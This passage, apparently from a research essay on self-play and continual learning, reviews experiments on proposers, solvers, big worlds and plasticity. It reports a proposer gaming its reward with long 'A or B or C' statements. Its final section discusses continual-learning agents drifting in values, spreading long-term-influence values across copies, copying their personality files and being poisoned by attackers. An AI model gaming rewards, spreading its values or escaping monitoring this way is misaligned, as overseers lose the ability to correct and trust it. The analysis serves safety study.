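Most of these experiments are short, but Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer one in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* to find out why self-play plateaus. Their solver tried to prove 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Most of the statements came from school and undergraduate problems that other researchers had translated into Lean. The solver made eight attempts at each statement in each of about 200 training rounds.

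For each statement the solver had never proved, the proposer wrote a related but easier one. A third copy of the model, called the guide, scored the new statement for relevance and clarity. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeeded, the proposer's reward before rescaling was

(1 − *s*) × guide's score,

with no reward if every attempt failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30% in its batch. A statement that the solver proved in two attempts out of eight would earn 0.68 with a guide score of 0.9, but only 0.15 with a score of 0.2.

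#### The collapse into "or" statements

Without the guide, the proposer learned to exploit the difficulty part of its reward. More than 80% of its statements eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Such a statement can look difficult even though proving any one of its parts is enough. The solver received more problems it could learn from than with the guide, but proved fewer of the original statements. With the guide, the generated problems kept roughly the same form and length as the originals.

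Bailey and colleagues estimated where each method would level off by fitting a curve to the share of the original statements proved so far:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the number of attempts and statements the model has generated, *R*₀ is the starting share and *A* is the ceiling. *C*_mid sets when the curve rises, and *B* sets how steeply. The estimated ceiling was 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the original statements. After 6.3 million generations, the seven-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the original statements than a model almost a hundred times larger could prove with four attempts per statement.

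The guide contributed only a small part of this. The estimated ceiling was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. The unsolved statements mattered more. When the proposer had neither these statements nor the guide, the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer still wrote many difficult problems, but they did not help with the ones the researchers wanted solved.

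A frozen proposer did better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than either version that learned while seeing the unsolved statements. The solver soon mastered most of the frozen proposer's problems, and the number it could still learn from fell over time. This fits premise 2, the claim that tasks made by designers or programs run out, at least for a frozen proposer of this size.

The estimated ceilings don't show that learning must end. The formula always levels off, and the score is the percentage of a fixed list of statements that the solver has proved, so it could never exceed 100%. The score also can't measure whether the solver is learning mathematics that the list doesn't test.

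### Filtering mattered more than the reward

The guide changes the proposer's reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that it matters more which problems enter training. They used a loop like Absolute Zero's, in which the solver predicts the output of a Python program. Their filter ran each program twice and accepted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times.

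The researchers ran the experiment with and without the filter and tried two rewards for the solver. One reward was for correct answers, and the other was for agreement among the solver's 16 attempts at a problem. Under the second, an answer given in 12 of the attempts earned 12/16, whether or not it was right. They repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language whose programs always return a single whole number.

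| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | Correct answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correct answers | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

With the filter, the solver improved even when its reward never used the right answer. Without the filter, no reward prevented collapse in Python. A solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Rewarding correct answers failed because the proposer increasingly wrote programs whose outputs varied from run to run, so there was no stable answer to learn. Outputs could not vary this way in the tiny language, where solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy.

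Even the runs that rewarded only agreement used an outside check, because the filter had to run every program. These results therefore don't show that a model can improve without any contact with the outside. Accuracy remained at 65% even when the filter let through 20% of the faulty programs, but it fell below 1% when the filter let through 40%.

Checking problems also did not sustain the supply of new ones. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the problems that the proposer wrote under the strict filter entered the training pool. The solver at first trained on problems already in the pool, then stagnated. Loosening the filter didn't help, because too few problems were at the right difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

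### New material and the right difficulty

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that outside material and an adapting partner contribute different things. Its proposer writes whole environments as Python programs, such as a game with hidden rules that the solver discovers by taking actions. The proposer starts from passages in a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents and keeps a memory of earlier environments that were hard for the solver.

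The proposer also writes a hint for each environment. Part of the proposer's reward is the solver's average score with the hint minus its average score without it. This gap serves the same purpose as the regret in PAIRED, but measuring it doesn't require a second agent.

The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model and then removed different parts of the system. In the table, variety is the effective number of distinct environments per 100, and the score is each version's best average on eight benchmarks.

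| Version | Variety | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Not applicable | 50.2 |
| Full system | 68 | 58.3 |
| No documents | 4 | 53.5 |
| No memory | Not reported | 53.2 |
| Documents, but no proposer training or memory | 70 | 40.5 |
| Fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5 from documents | Not reported | 53.0 |

Without documents, variety almost disappeared. At one point the proposer wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row, even though it was still learning and had its memory. When the proposer had documents but no learning or memory, its environments were as varied as in the full system, but the solver ended up almost ten points worse than before training. The variety therefore came from the documents, while learning and memory made the environments useful to the solver.

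The table's comparisons are not fully controlled. The version with an untrained proposer also lacked the memory, so it doesn't show how much harm each omission did. The GPT-5.5 version both fixed the set of environments in advance and used a different model to write them. Still, SCOPE and SPICE support the same conclusion, that a proposer that stops learning gives the solver less useful tasks, even when new documents keep arriving.

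Together, the experiments suggest that co-adaptation selects what the solver should learn next, while grounding, meaning contact with something outside the model, supplies what is new. The proposer does slightly more than select, since in SPICE it also built a harder question from the same passage. Grounding doesn't automatically produce new problems, either. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports that a proposer rewarded for problems that push the solver in the same direction as a set of reference proofs can learn to copy the problems in its prompt. An extra reward for novelty reduced the copying.

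This division of labour suggests that neither a learning partner nor a large store of material is enough on its own. When the two roles share the same knowledge and nothing new comes in, they can adapt to each other while their tasks become narrower. With a large store of material, someone or something still has to find the parts that an improved learner has not yet mastered.

### Is a human-written corpus another learner?

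A defender of the claim could make the same reply about SPICE, SCOPE and SPADE as about OMNI-EPIC. They could argue that the novelty still comes from other learners, because people who learned from one another wrote the documents.

The reply is right about where much of the text came from. But the documents did not change as the solver improved, and their authors took no part in the training. Counting the authors would also mean counting the people who built the simulators, wrote the rules of Go and designed the training algorithms.

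A document may also be useful because of the facts it reports, rather than because a person wrote it. The passage about the eclipse gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon. People measured these diameters but did not invent them, and an instrument could supply the same numbers without the text. An experiment could test this by comparing proposers that read human writing with proposers that read only measurements, giving both the same amount of new information.

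#### Proof checkers and program runs

Proof checkers and program runs let us test whether outside material helps only because it contains the work of other learners. If so, these sources should contribute nothing beyond what their designers knew. People wrote Lean and Python, but fixed rules determine Lean's verdict on a new proof and a program's output, even if nobody has seen the proof or program before. The verdicts in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* let a solver prove statements that it could not prove at the start, and program runs separated stable loops from collapsing ones in *Survive or Collapse*.

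Neither experiment fully answers the reply, because both began with models trained on human text, and Bailey and colleagues' proposer also needed statements that people had chosen. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) also removed the human text, starting with two small networks with random weights. One network, the generator, wrote programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation. The other, the learner, tried to predict the programs' output bytes.

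The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by adding random bytes. Their final reward was

*r* = |⟨*g*, *P* ⊙ (θ_half − θ_now)⟩|.

Here θ_now denotes the learner's current weights, and θ_half denotes its weights after half as many rounds. *g* is the change in weights that would most quickly increase the learner's error on the new output, and *P* rescales it. The reward is large when learning from the output would continue the learner's recent progress. The reward should be small for output the learner has mastered, because *g* is close to zero, and for random bytes, because *g* doesn't line up with past progress.

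Without training on any natural data, the learners became steadily better at predicting human text, images, music and speech as the researchers used more computing power. Learners trained on programs drawn at random from the same language improved much more slowly. The generator produced a program for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, while random drawing would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average. When the researchers trained new learners on programs from successive stages of the run, programs from later stages had more structure to learn and led to better predictions.

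This is good evidence that computation can supply new, learnable material that no person wrote, and that an adapting generator finds it faster. It fits the broad reading, but on the strict reading this generator is a borderline case, like other trained generators. The models were tiny, with fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used some text and DNA data to choose the training settings.

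Programs also can't supply facts that depend on how a particular world happens to be. Computing from random weights would never reveal the diameter of the Moon, for example, and Cowsik and colleagues say such facts must come from interaction with the world. The reply about human authors is strongest when the subject is people themselves, such as a language, a legal system or the latest fashion. New material on these subjects exists because people keep learning from and responding to one another, and a corpus stays new only if somebody keeps adding to it.

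## Whether a world without other agents can keep a learner learning

According to premise 3, a learner eventually masters any world that does not adapt to it. The Moon's diameter and the axioms of arithmetic, for example, stay the same however much anyone learns about them. If a lone learner could study such things forever and keep finding something new, premise 3 would be false. Theorists have shown that a learner may have to keep learning forever in a world like this, but it is harder to show that such a world can supply endless novelty.

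### Problems whose best agents never settle

Abel and colleagues give an exact meaning to settling on a policy. An agent λ "reaches" a set of basic policies if, after some history *h*, it acts exactly like one of them, λ_B, from then on:

λ(*hh*′) = λ_B(*hh*′) for every possible continuation *h*′.

A continual learner never reaches the set, and in continual reinforcement learning all the best agents are continual learners.

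One example from Abel and colleagues contains no other agents. A learner moves around a grid that has ten versions, each with a different best policy. The version has a 0.1% chance of changing at every step, and the learner cannot see which one is active. They compared two forms of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring. One kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate, and the other gradually reduced its adjustments to zero. Over 250 runs, the one that kept adjusting earned more reward.

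This problem requires endless learning, but it contains only ten versions of the grid. A learner with enough memory could store a policy for each version, work out from recent rewards which version it was in, and follow this one rule forever. If the set of basic policies included that rule, the problem would no longer be continual. Abel and colleagues reply that the set is not arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit which policies an agent can use.

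### The big world hypothesis

In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*, Javed and Sutton (2024) proposed that in many problems the world is vastly larger than the agent, so the agent can never store the best policy for all of it. It does better to track the world, continually adjusting to the part it is in now and giving up what it knew about other parts.

Suppose an agent walks in one direction around a ring of 20 squares and predicts the colour of each square before stepping onto it. Ten neighbouring squares are black, the other ten are white, and the ring never changes.

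| Memory | What the agent does | Errors per lap |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always predicts the same colour | 10 |
| 1 bit | Predicts the last colour it saw | 2 |
| 25 bits | Stores a map of the ring and its own position | 0 after the first lap |

The agent with one bit has to change its prediction twice on every lap, forever. If the two basic policies are "predict black" and "predict white", it is a continual learner even though its world never changes. It makes a fifth as many errors as an agent that settles on either policy. Sutton, Koop and Silver had already used a similar puzzle in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* to show that tracking can beat any algorithm that converges to a fixed solution, and they found the same advantage in a program that played Go.

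#### Does relearning count as novelty?

The agent with one bit of memory learns nothing on its hundredth lap that it did not learn on its first. Each change of colour surprises it, but a longer history never makes the next change easier to predict, so the sequence fails the learnability test. Like the robot that relearns its summer and winter routines, the agent keeps relearning because its memory is poor, and 24 more bits would end its learning altogether.

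A big world supplies open-ended novelty only if it also contains structure that a learner can keep uncovering. If the ring were instead an endless corridor with black and white stretches of random length, the agent would always be entering new territory. But once it knew how long the stretches tended to be, it would have nothing more to learn.

The big world hypothesis therefore refutes premise 3 if "mastered" means that the learner can stop learning, but not the version the argument needs, which is that a learner eventually has nothing new to learn from a world that does not adapt.

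Sutton's defence of the hypothesis also gives some support to the view that a learner needs other agents. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, he called it obvious that the world is far more complex than any agent, because it contains many other agents. If that were the only reason, the hypothesis would hardly apply to a world without them. But he also mentioned the friction and wear in a robot's motors, which would be hard to predict even if the robot were alone.

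#### When is a world big?

Whether a world is big depends on how the learner's memory compares with the world's complexity. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) formalizes this for a decision maker with *M* memory states facing a problem of complexity *N*. If *M* grows faster than *N*, a simple learning rule gets arbitrarily close to ideal learning. For example, if *M* equals *N*^1.5, the learner has 10 memory states per unit of complexity when *N* is 100, and 100 per unit when *N* is 10,000.

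If *M* grows no faster than *N*, the world is big. Performance eventually gets worse as both grow, even though the decision maker has more memory in total. This result assumes that the decision maker cannot narrow the possibilities in advance to a small, likely group.

Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, tried to build a big world from one fixed rule. Their world is a row of cells that are each on or off, and a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. This rule, Rule 110, can carry out any computation if the row is infinitely long. Their experiments used a row of 32 cells with its ends joined. A neural network received 16 of the cells as input and predicted their values up to 16 steps ahead. Hidden cells affect the edges of the visible region after one step and can affect its middle after eight, so the network's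 input never includes everything it needs.

Doubling the network's capacity roughly halved its error on the longer predictions. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues want error in a big world to keep falling with capacity at every scale, so that the lowest possible error for an agent of capacity *c* is proportional to 1/*c*ᵏ, where *k* is a positive constant. If *k* = 1, an agent with ten times the capacity can reach a tenth of the error. The ring of coloured squares does not meet this requirement, because capacity beyond 25 bits does not reduce the error further.

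The experiment covers only a small range, though. A row of 32 cells has about 4.3 billion possible states, and the researchers restarted it from a new number every 100 steps to keep it from looping. An agent that could see the whole row would need only the rule's eight lines to predict it perfectly. Much of what keeps the network learning is therefore information it cannot see, not a regularity it has yet to discover.

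Kumar, Jeon and colleagues also point out that an agent does not always benefit from continuing to learn from a stream of new information. If every past observation is equally useful for predicting the future, an agent with a full memory gains nothing by replacing an old observation with a new one, so the best agent can stop learning.

### An agent computed inside its own world

A larger memory could turn most big worlds into small ones, but not a world that contains the agent modelling it. *Embedded World-Models* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018) explains that a complete model of such a world would have to include the agent itself, so the agent's model of itself would need to be as big as the whole agent.

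Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, turned this idea into a theory of continual learning. They consider worlds like the Game of Life on an infinite grid, where every cell follows the same local rule and a patch of cells can work as a computer. An agent is one of these patches, so however large it is, the world around it is larger. Its inner cells hold its memory, and the cells around its boundary carry observations in and actions out.

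#### Interactivity

They then propose a goal for the agent called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here "future" is the record of the agent's observations and actions over the next *T* steps. K(future) is its complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. K(future | past) is the length of the shortest such program when it can also read the agent's past. The table gives rough values for three kinds of behaviour, each recorded as 1,000 bits.

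| The next 1,000 bits | Complexity | Complexity given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 10 | About 10 | About 0 |
| New coin tosses | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 0 |
| An exact repeat of 1,000 earlier coin tosses | About 1,000 | About 10 | About 990 |

Lewandowski and colleagues compare this balance to the novelty and learnability tests. All-zero behaviour is too simple to score, and random behaviour is too unpredictable. The last row shows a weakness in the comparison, because an agent that memorised one random sequence and repeated it forever would get a high score without doing anything new.

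They proved that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity and that more capacity allows more interactivity. They also proved that an agent that maximises interactivity does worse if it stops learning. In the part of the proof about simple machines, however, "stops learning" means that nothing in the machine's memory changes. Even an agent repeating a memorised sequence would count as learning under this definition, because it has to keep track of its place.

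#### The version that a computer can train

No program can compute K exactly for every sequence, so the researchers replaced complexity with prediction error. The agent has a policy that chooses actions and a predictor that forecasts them. Its score over the next *T* steps is

Σ [(error of a frozen predictor)² − (error of a learning predictor)²].

Both predictors start as copies of the agent's current one, so the frozen copy already includes what the agent has learned. Repeating a memorised sequence therefore no longer scores well. To score well, the agent has to behave in a way that its current predictor gets wrong but would soon learn to predict.

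Stopping lowers this score. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. If the policy stops changing, the predictor can catch up with it, and the score falls.

The main objection is that the goal itself rewards learning, so the best agent unsurprisingly never stops learning. The theorem doesn't show that an agent with some other goal, such as finding food or proving theorems, would need to keep learning in the same world.

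#### A shifting wave

The researchers tested the goal on agents that observed nothing but their own actions. Each action was a list of 1,000 numbers, which the policy calculated from the previous action. At every step, the training program did the following:

1. It used the policy to generate the next ten actions.
2. It measured how well a frozen predictor and a learning predictor forecast them.
3. It adjusted the policy to widen the gap between the two.
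4. It took one action and updated the real predictor.

The results depended on the type of policy network. A deep linear network has several layers, but each layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network can represent only a linear function. These networks sustained their interactivity throughout the experiment, and adding layers raised it considerably. The other networks used ReLU, a common operation that sets negative numbers to zero and lets a network represent much more complicated functions. Their interactivity collapsed, and their actions lost any predictable pattern.

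The successful networks produced a wave whose shape kept shifting. A linear predictor could follow the wave briefly without updating its weights, but had to keep learning to follow it for longer. There is no evidence that the wave was useful for any other task. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a certain level of interactivity could also learn any useful behaviour that requires no more than that level, but they did not test this.

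The experiment is still relevant to the strict reading of the claim, because one agent kept changing its own task with no other present. Lewandowski and colleagues compare the method to self-play, since the policy works against a frozen copy of the agent's own predictor. But the experiment shows sustained change, not open-ended novelty. A learner that kept repeating the same series of waves would score as well as one that kept inventing new behaviour, provided its predictor forgot the earlier waves.

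### Mathematics as a source of problems

Mathematics offers a learner much more to learn than waves do, and it does not respond to the learner. The axioms of arithmetic determine which statements follow from them. Work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 implies that no program can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it follows from the usual axioms.

No formula, however fast it grows, can put an upper limit on the length of proof that a theorem of *n* symbols could need. If one existed, a program could settle any statement by checking every possible proof up to that length, which would contradict the result of Church and Turing. A learner that could prove every theorem with a proof of up to a million lines would still have infinitely many theorems left.

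Arithmetic is undecidable, which means that no single method can correctly settle every statement in it. A learner therefore cannot finish the subject by mastering one method, as it could with multiplication, where the numbers can get longer forever but the same method solves every problem.

#### What undecidability does not guarantee

Undecidability does not guarantee that the remaining problems are learnable, as the busy beaver problem shows. The problem is to find the largest number of steps that a very simple computer with *n* internal states can take before it stops, ignoring computers that never stop. The answers for one to five states are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No program can calculate the whole list, and any fixed set of axioms is enough to determine only finitely many entries. A learner working from those axioms would never run out of problems, but at some point it would stop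 solving them.

It also does not guarantee that a learner has anything to gain except speed. A program that checks all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find a proof of every theorem without learning anything. That search would take far too long to be practical, so a learner can improve by finding proofs sooner. Whether it can keep improving depends on whether the theorems it has proved help it prove the next ones, which logic does not settle.

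#### Starting from axioms alone

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a system called Minimo. In separate experiments on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, a language model started with random weights and only the axioms of the subject. It wrote its own conjectures, under a restriction that ensured each was at least a meaningful statement. The same model then guided a search for proofs.

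Training rewarded conjectures that were provable but hard for the current model. As the model got better at proving, earlier conjectures became easy and it had to find harder ones. It also learned from failed searches, because a search that fails to prove its target often proves something else. The conjectures got harder during training, and the model got better at proving theorems that people had written.

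Minimo is a cleaner test than self-guided self-play in Lean, which needed problems chosen by people and a model trained on human text. Minimo had only one learner and a set of axioms, so its progress can't have come from human mathematicians' writings. But its runs covered only a few rounds in elementary subjects, so they show that axioms can supply a curriculum, not that the curriculum continues indefinitely. On the broad reading of the claim, the conjecturing side would still count as adapting to the proving side, even though one model does both.

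#### Records for elliptic curves

Research on elliptic curves shows how hard it is to tell whether even one mathematical topic will run out of new things to learn. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. A line through two solutions whose coordinates are fractions usually meets the curve at a third such solution, so a few solutions can generate many more. The curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others this way.

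In 2024, the mathematicians Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve with a rank of at least 29. Between August and November 2026, people searching with the help of AI raised the record to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). Searching for the curves did not change their ranks or make them harder to find.

It is less clear how much a learner gains from each record. The 2026 searches relied on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, so a higher rank does not always require a new idea. Mathematicians also don't know whether ranks have a maximum. If there is one, this series of records will end, although other mathematical problems will remain.

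Mathematics is still the strongest candidate for a counterexample to premise 3. More memory and computing time will always bring more theorems within reach, so nobody can master all of mathematics. A defender of the premise would have to argue that the learner eventually stops learning anything useful from new theorems. Nothing in Minimo's results suggests that this happens early.

### Experiments on the physical world

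Experiments can teach a learner facts that it could not calculate from axioms. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues used the double-slit experiment to argue that AI needs to generate new data, and then proposed adding more agents. But nothing in the apparatus was learning. Light behaved as it always had, and physicists discovered something new because they set up an experiment to observe it.

Even an unchanging world can present harder problems as a learner improves, because the learner's progress changes which problem comes next. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was turning about 43 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's theory predicted. Only people who already had an accurate theory and precise measurements could notice such a small difference. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it in 1915 and raised new questions.

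Some measurements don't have this effect. An extra decimal place of a physical constant is new, but the earlier digits don't help anyone predict it, and it usually changes nothing else that a learner believes. There may be only a finite number of basic physical laws. Even then, there would be plenty to learn about their consequences, just as there is plenty to learn about chess despite its few rules.

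Javed argues in the Sequoia Capital interview that simulations cannot replace this kind of experience. His example is a drone that flies by echolocation, like a bat. Someone would need to understand the problem well to write suitable training data, whereas a drone could learn from its own flights. The interviewer objected that self-driving car companies had trained successfully in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators whenever they differed from the real world, so the new information still came from outside the simulation.

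The history of science supports the idea that the novelty in an experiment can come from something that does not learn. But scientists compete, teach and criticise one another, so their history is not evidence that one system could keep making discoveries without colleagues. Testing that would require a much longer experiment than any described so far.

### Goals that the learner sets itself

A lone learner in a rich world still has to choose what to attempt. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2013) proposed a general procedure for this in *PowerPlay*. The program searches for a new task together with a change to its own problem solver, and it accepts the pair only if three conditions hold:

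- The old solver cannot do the new task.
- The changed solver can do it.
- The changed solver can still do every earlier task.

The search tries simple combinations first, so each new task tends to lie just beyond what the solver can already do. The last condition also prevents the learner from forgetting a skill and then counting relearning it as progress.

The conditions don't prevent trivial progress. A solver could learn to print 73,914, then 73,915, and so on, and every step would qualify. Schmidhuber partly addresses this problem by letting the program count a more efficient solver for old tasks as an achievement. A solver that had memorised a thousand sums could then make progress by replacing the memorised answers with a general method for addition, which would also free some of its memory.

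Retaining every skill also takes computation and memory. If the program retested every earlier task after each new one, learning 1,000 tasks would require 499,500 retests, even if every change worked the first time. It can reduce this number by retesting only the tasks that use the part of the solver it changed. But a solver with finite memory will eventually have to lose an old skill to add a new one, unless it finds another way to compress what it knows.

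PowerPlay therefore shows that a learner can set its own tasks without a rival, but whether those tasks are worth learning depends on the world in which it looks for them.

### When the learner can no longer learn

A learner that has stopped improving may have exhausted its world, or it may have lost the ability to learn from it. Both look the same on a performance graph. One way to tell them apart is to give the latest tasks to a new learner of the same design. If the new learner improves and the old one does not, there is still something to learn from the tasks.

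Kumar, Jeon and colleagues express a related distinction as a formula for a predictor with limited capacity:

average error = forgetting + implasticity

Forgetting is information about the future that the agent had and then discarded. Implasticity is information about the future that was in the agent's latest observation but that it failed to take in. Discarding a fact that will never be useful again does no harm. An agent that has stopped learning no longer forgets anything, but in a world that keeps providing useful information, its implasticity never falls to zero.

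#### Loss of plasticity

Standard neural networks can gradually lose the ability to learn even when their tasks get no harder. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, and in each one it had to tell apart two kinds of object in ImageNet photographs. The pairs came in random order, so later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones.

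The network classified 89% of test images correctly on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a linear network. The tasks were still new, but over time many of the network's units had stopped responding to any input, its weights had grown, and its remaining units had become less varied.

A new network starts with small random weights, which give it many different features to build on. Training gradually reduces this variety. The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a small fraction of the least useful units with new random ones, and it prevented the decline.

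Later work has found the same problem in other settings, as well as other partial remedies. In the Rule 110 world, some networks stopped learning when they had to predict many steps ahead, and pulling their weights back towards their starting values helped. The ReLU networks' collapse in the interactivity experiment also looks like a failure of the learner, because linear networks with the same goal did not collapse. Lewandowski and colleagues caution that their training method may have contributed. Their networks had at most four layers, but calculating the effect of ten learning steps made them behave during training like networks of 40 layers, which are harder to train.

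In the 2026 interview, Sutton said that catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old knowledge, is "totally curable". He proposes adding new random units and giving every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop systems that keep learning in this way, but they gave no results in the interview.

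#### AgarCL

In *The Cell Must Go On*, Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2026) tested several of these remedies in a world that never resets. Their platform, AgarCL, copies the online game Agar.io, in which a player controls a cell that grows by eating food pellets and smaller cells. A cell loses 0.2% of its mass every second, so it has to keep eating. Its speed is 100/mass^0.439, so a cell with a mass of 1,000 moves about a fifth as fast as a new cell with a mass of 25. Tactics that work for a small cell may therefore fail for a large one.

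The other players in these AgarCL experiments follow rules written by the researchers and do not learn. When one of them eats the learner's cell, it keeps the extra mass while the learner starts again, so the game's state can keep changing even though its rules stay the same.

To test whether continued learning mattered, Mohamed and colleagues used an easier version of the game, with 1,024 pellets instead of 500. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and froze their policies after 32 or 48 million steps. With eight other players, the frozen agents did well at first, but their performance eventually collapsed. It did not collapse with four other players.

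This is evidence that a fixed policy can fail without rivals that learn. It is weaker evidence of open-ended novelty, because the frozen agents may have reached situations they had seen too rarely in training. A policy trained on enough of those situations might have kept working indefinitely.

In the easier game, ordinary PPO began to get worse before 100 million frames. Three methods for preserving plasticity, including continual backpropagation, avoided this decline and tended to score higher on average, although results varied widely between runs. None of them played well, and in the full game they showed little sign of learning. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the main obstacles there are exploring effectively and connecting actions to rewards that come much later. They used standard settings for the three methods, so better tuning might improve the results.

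A plateau in a world without other learners is therefore poor evidence for premise 3 unless researchers have ruled out a failure of the learner. Adding learning rivals would not help a network that can no longer learn from anything. AgarCL could provide a fairer test if researchers replaced its scripted players with learning ones, kept the reward the same, and regularly introduced a new network to check whether it could still learn from each version of the game.

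## What the answer means for aligning systems that keep learning

Aligning an AI system means getting it to act as its developers and users intend. Developers do most of this work before release, by training a model, testing it and then freezing it. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 keynote talk, points out that many alignment and testing methods assume a single model that stays the same. That assumption fails if a model keeps learning after release, no matter where its new tasks come from. The source still matters, because it affects what behaviour the continued training rewards and who can stop that training.

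### How a model's values could change after release

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, describes several ways a language-model agent's goals and values could change after release.

One consequence is that developers lose control over what the agent's training generalises to. Before release, a company can choose the training environments, remove any that reward cheating and add examples of good behaviour. After release, the agent learns from whatever work its users give it. The post compares this to learning on the job, where people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. Such training may also change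 how the agent behaves on other tasks. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations.

An agent could also reorganise its values by thinking about them. The researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematisation. The agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, as people do when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who care mainly about maximising welfare. The result may be welcome, such as greater concern for animals, or terrible, such as a willingness to kill to end suffering.

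According to the post, agents can be expected to reflect in this way when their goals conflict, when human preferences are unclear, or when their understanding of the world changes. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, concluded that personal identity is just psychological continuity. He then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about other people's. A continual learner can keep such conclusions, whereas a chatbot without memory loses them when the conversation ends.

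If many copies of an agent share a memory or receive the same weight updates, a change in one copy can reach all the others. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that values aimed at long-term influence are especially likely to spread this way, because a copy that holds them has a reason to pass them on.

Tests before release would also reveal less about the system people end up using. Developers can now run a model through thousands of test scenarios automatically. But a deployed agent may have months of memories, and its behaviour may depend on how one event led to another. That history would be hard to fake, and repeatedly testing the deployed agent would be expensive. Removing dangerous information from the original training data would also help less, because the agent could learn it later. An attacker could supply it one harmless-looking example at a time.

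#### What safety researchers expect

The sequence's writers asked a small group of AI safety researchers about an earlier draft of these arguments and published the answers of nine. Respondents could skip questions, so the totals vary:

- Eight of nine expected language-model agents that learn continually to reflect on their goals.
- Three of seven expected this reflection to cause significant goal drift in early "transformative" agents, meaning agents able to do most of the work that people are now paid for.
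- Five of seven put the chance of widespread continual learners within three years below 50%.
- Four of six put the chance that the first transformative systems would be continual learners above 50%.

All the answers fell on the same side of the midpoint on only three of 18 numerical questions. One of the three was whether continual learning would give attackers more opportunities to corrupt a model through training, and everyone who answered thought it would. The sample is too small to represent the field, and it included Mallen, who made the argument about spreading values that the sequence uses. But the answers show that people who worry about reflection disagree about whether it will change an agent's goals.

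### Bounded and readable updates

According to the post, all these risks are much more severe when updates are unbounded and unreadable. A bounded update keeps an agent close to the version its developers tested. A readable update might be a note in plain language rather than a change to billions of weights. If an agent stores what it learns as notes, a monitor can look for worrying changes in its goals, and developers can delete the notes responsible. The main drawback is that text is easy to copy, so an agent could reproduce its personality by copying a few files, without stealing its own weights.

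A bound on change also conflicts with open-ended learning, because an agent that must stay close to its tested version can learn only so much, just as a Go player can learn only so much on a finite board. Developers could avoid this limit by testing the changed agent and making it the new reference point. The post considers a similar arrangement plausible, in which companies keep freely learning agents mostly in-house and release snapshots as often as they can test them. But if developers let the rate of misbehavior in tests rise by 0.2 percentage points with each snapshot, it could rise by ten points over fifty snapshots. They would therefore have to compare each snapshot with the original as well as with its predecessor.

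Researchers have proposed mathematical versions of a bound for models that learn by changing their weights. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that training should minimise

*L* + λ*R* − γ*M*.

Here *L* measures how badly the model meets people's current preferences, and *R* measures how far it has moved from earlier versions that behaved well. *M* is an optional term for what the model retains from records of past preferences, and λ and γ are the weights on *R* and *M*. According to the survey, the target moves as laws, norms and known failures change. A large λ could therefore preserve outdated behaviour along with good behaviour.

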